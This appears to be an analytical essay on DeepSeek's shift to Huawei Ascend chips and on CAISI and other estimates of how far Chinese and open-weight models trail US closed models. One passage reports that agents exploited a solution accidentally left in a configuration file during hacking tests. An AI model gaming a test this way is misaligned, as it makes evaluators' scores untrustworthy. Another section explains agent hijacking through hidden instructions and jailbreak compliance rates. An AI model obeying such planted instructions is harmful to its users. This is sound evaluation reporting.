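DeepSeek prepared V4 to run on Huawei's chips before releasing it, again for inference. It let Chinese chipmakers test the model in advance but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same chance. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* describes this as a departure from normal practice.

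The first detailed evidence about training a DeepSeek model of this size on Ascend came from another organisation in June 2026. According to a Shenzhen government post cited by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, with Huawei as one of several partners, post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters to make the model better at turning practical planning problems into mathematics.

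Its paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), reports that communication between chips initially took up 52.2% of the time they spent running the training code. Model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical computing capacity that goes into the model's own calculations, was only 11.67%. The team changed how it divided the model among the chips, moved some work to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest routines, which raised utilisation to 34.22%. Utilisation nearly tripled on the same type of chip, so the earlier complaints about Ascend's software were probably justified, and the problem was at least partly fixable.

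Sparse attention was especially awkward. V4 uses a version of DSA, the sparse attention method from V3.2-Exp. Its routines took about a quarter of the chips' non-communication time, most of which went to fetching scattered data while the arithmetic units sat largely idle. DeepSeek's efficient designs can thus make training on Ascend harder, even though they reduce the total arithmetic.

The run was stable but small. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), reports more than 1,500 steps over several days, with no skipped steps or numerical breakdowns. At the final speed of 27 seconds a step, 1,500 steps take about 11 hours. At the illustrative rate of one failure per chip every five years, 1,000 chips would have a failure about every 44 hours, so a run of this length would have a few at most. Training a new base on trillions of tokens takes far longer and usually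 more chips, and this experiment did not test whether Ascend chips could handle that.

DeepSeek has since put much more of its own engineering into Ascend. On 30 September 2026 it published Ascend versions of the core software that runs its models. Shan and Patel (2026) describe the release in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* and argue that each company supplies what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

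DeepSeek says that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live inference traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In the figures DeepSeek published from its own service, the average request over a two-hour period contained about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek had already stored most of the input from earlier requests, so the wait would be longer for entirely new documents. The code it released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but this does not show that DeepSeek runs them itself, because developers outside China can use the code too.

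Training on Ascend is still at the planning stage. Liang told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority, and that Huawei might begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek intended to train its next-generation V5 on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats the report but gives no date for the training run.

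## What the releases and the delay were taken to show about the gap with US models

Commentators treated DeepSeek's updates and the absence of R2 as evidence of how far China trailed the United States in AI, but they often mixed up three different gaps.

DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and open-weight, so people used the same scores to argue about either of two gaps. One is between Chinese and American models, and the other is between open-weight models and closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. The second gap also appears among American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss trailed its closed GPT-5 on every test in the table further down.

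There is also a gap between the models a company sells and those it holds back. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, explains that the company first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because of its skill at hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, ran that model on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4, about 19 points behind the publicly available GPT-5.5 (40.7) and 36 behind Mythos Preview (57.2).

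### What people concluded in 2025

In June, The Information had blamed US export controls for R2's delay, so people who thought the controls were working pointed to the missing model. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers the controls, said, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

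In his statement, Lutnick did not credit export controls with the US lead, and test scores could not show that the controls caused it. The Financial Times account of R2 also complicates the argument that they did, because it attributes the delay to Chinese officials encouraging DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. A defender of the controls could reply that Beijing would have had less reason to promote Huawei's chips if Washington had not restricted Nvidia's.

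In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who develops open models, argued that DeepSeek had achieved near-frontier performance while spending far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the US government would not have published its evaluation of DeepSeek if Chinese models were no threat. Some measurements support the claim about performance. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average three months behind the best models overall. On SemiAnalysis's composite of benchmarks, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

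DeepSeek was matching American models that were no longer the newest, which weakens this argument. When V3 came out in December 2024, OpenAI had been offering its first reasoning model, o1-preview, for three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind at its release, the same number of days that had passed since o1-preview came out.

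DeepSeek offered some support for a different reading, that it was choosing efficiency over a headline model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the company limited the length of the model's reasoning to reduce cost and response time. But Liang was reportedly dissatisfied with R2, which suggests that DeepSeek wanted a stronger model and did not yet have one. And although sparse attention made each token cheaper, DeepSeek's models used more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro. On Codeforces problems, V3.2-Speciale needed an average of 77,000 tokens to reach a rating of 2701, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 2708 with 22,000. Even V3.2, with its limited reasoning, used 42,000 for a rating of 2386.

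### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The percentage scores below come from a table CAISI published in December with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
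|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
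| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |

These scores confirm that DeepSeek's updates improved its models. Between January and August, its SWE-bench score more than doubled, narrowing its gap with GPT-5 from 37.6 points to 8.2. On Cybench, the gap narrowed from 56.8 points to 33.5. MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed, as in DeepSeek's own tests.

The table also gives different answers about the different gaps. V3.1 trailed the best closed American model on all seven tests, but it beat gpt-oss, the open American model, on five. It lost to gpt-oss only on the two hacking tests. (The larger version of gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, far fewer than V3.1.)

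According to NIST's summary, the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. This percentage is relative, so Opus 4's lead on SWE-bench counts as 22% even though its score of 66.7 is only 12 points above V3.1's 54.8. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 33 points. The Cybench scores may not be exact, because CAISI later disclosed that agents had found a solution it had accidentally left in a configuration file, but a few such leaks would not explain a difference that large.

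### Why DeepSeek's own SWE-bench score was higher

DeepSeek reported a score of 66.0 for V3.1 using its internal framework, 11 points higher than CAISI measured. The score depends partly on the software that gives the model its tools, returns their results and decides when to stop. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI attributed such discrepancies to differences in agent set-ups, token budgets and tools, as well as to chance and variations in the data.

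In CAISI's 2026 evaluations, each SWE-bench attempt could use up to 500,000 weighted tokens. Output tokens counted in full, distinct input tokens counted at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, counted a further 2%. Repeated input adds up because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 400,000 distinct ones, but took in 10 million including rereading, would use 100,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 392,000 weighted tokens. A developer that allows a larger budget can expect its model to solve some additional tasks.

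CAISI's conditions also lowered the American scores. GPT-5 scored 74.9 in DeepSeek's V3.2 paper and 63.0 in CAISI's test. V3.1 trailed it by 8.9 points on the developers' figures and by 8.2 on CAISI's, so DeepSeek's higher score for V3.1 did not make the gap look smaller, but it did make V3.1 look like a bigger advance over R1-0528. CAISI and DeepSeek's August comparison both gave R1-0528 44.6, but V3.1 scored 21.4 points higher than that in DeepSeek's framework and only 10.2 higher in CAISI's test.

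### Cost, security and the critics

CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5-mini.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

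Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece. The official language gives some grounds for the charge, since Lutnick described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to warn against relying on foreign models. That language is a reason to look closely at the headlines, but it doesn't make the scores wrong. CAISI's figures show DeepSeek improving quickly and outscoring Opus 4 on several tests. Hartford also stressed that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, but NIST does not allege any in its summary.

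Another complaint was that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common in open models. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but a single model is a thin basis for comparison. Later evidence partly supports Hartford's view that DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training. In 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese and open, with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. Anyone who runs open weights privately can remove the refusals altogether, so the hijacking result matters more to honest users than resistance to jailbreaks.

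Hartford objected to CAISI's private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce them. The complaint is fair, but developers can't train their models on private questions, so private tests are a useful check on public ones.

The cost comparison is weak because its 35% figure covers only one US model, while NIST's heading states that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". Hartford said CAISI gave no method, but Daily Security Review reports that CAISI paired V3.1 with a smaller US model of similar ability and acknowledged the limits of this. The comparison was also going out of date, because DeepSeek had just cut all its prices by at least half. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* points out that CAISI had not tested V3.2-Exp, which came out the same week. This omission matters little for capability, since V3.2-Exp was about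 level with the last version of V3.1, but it matters more for cost. If CAISI used DeepSeek's old prices for V3.1, work that cost $1.00 with V3.1 would cost 65 cents with GPT-5-mini and at most 50 cents with V3.2-Exp, assuming the same number of tokens.

### DeepSeek's own view

In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in the V3.2 paper that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". It blamed three shortcomings of open models: attention mechanisms that process long inputs inefficiently, too little computing power in post-training, and weak performance as agents. The second shortcoming somewhat supports the argument that a shortage of chips was holding DeepSeek back, although the passage does not mention export controls.

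DeepSeek's statement is about open and closed models, but the open developers it cites, MiniMax, Moonshot, Qwen and Zhipu, are all Chinese. The statement is surprisingly candid for a company announcing a new model. It also suits the announcement, since V3.2 includes a remedy for each of the three shortcomings, and DeepSeek says in the same introduction that the model significantly narrows the gap. DeepSeek gives no figures there for the trend, so later measurements are a better test of it.

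### Eight months or two

CAISI estimated the gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with a capability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

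p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI fitted the capabilities and difficulties that best account for all the results, then put the capabilities on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, each with an uncertainty of 28 points. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12 times, as high. (CAISI's GLM-5.2 report equates 400 points with a factor of ten, which would make it 14.)

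Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so the effect of 12 times the odds on GPT-5.5's success rate depends on how often V4 succeeds. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 92% of the time, and if V4 solves it 10% of the time, about 57%. But if V4 already succeeds 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than four points, so easy tests can make two very different models look alike.

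This is roughly what happened with V4. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 96% or 97%, and led by two points on FrontierScience. But it was well behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60%), on difficult hacking challenges (32% against 46%), and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63%).

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good reason to trust its estimate over DeepSeek's. But the eight-month gap it found depends on how it weighted those benchmarks. It gave five fields equal weight, and used only one test each for V4 in hacking and abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both tests, which together carried two fifths of the weight, while the three mathematics tests shared one fifth. Someone who mainly wanted a model for mathematics would have found V4 much closer to the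 frontier.

The cost comparison had meanwhile turned in DeepSeek's favour. On five of seven benchmarks, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This fits the view that DeepSeek cared about efficiency. But V4 Pro was by far its largest model, so the company had not given up on scale, and it may have made only small updates in 2025 partly because it had no choice.

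### Why the newer estimates differ

DeepSeek's problems did not hold up other Chinese companies to the same extent. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, although it was only a modest improvement on V3.1. By mid-2026 Z.ai had overtaken DeepSeek as well. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI did so in October 2026, as described by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The main estimates are:

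| Source | Date | Models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | best open models, average | general | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | best open models, average since January | general | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
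| AISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 3 months |

Much of the spread in estimates of the gap comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, or on close imitations of them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the hacking challenges on which V4 did poorly are public. DeepSeek had left them out of its own report. The test set-up matters too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

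The estimates do not agree on a trend either. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, a small move in the direction DeepSeek had described. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills had been between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The lag in months can therefore stay the same even as open models learn to do everything closed models could do a year earlier.

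The figures also depend on which dates are used. Raschka looks for the first publicly available closed model to match an open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. But Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Fable 5.1 was then 52 days old. The 52-day figure is a better measure of China's lag behind the United States, while the 64-day figure measures the lag of open weights. Neither accounts for models that American or Chinese companies had not released.

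In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin had used the same kind of backward comparison to forecast when open models would catch up with closed ones. On the forecast date, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337. The best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so China led the United States in open models by about three months.
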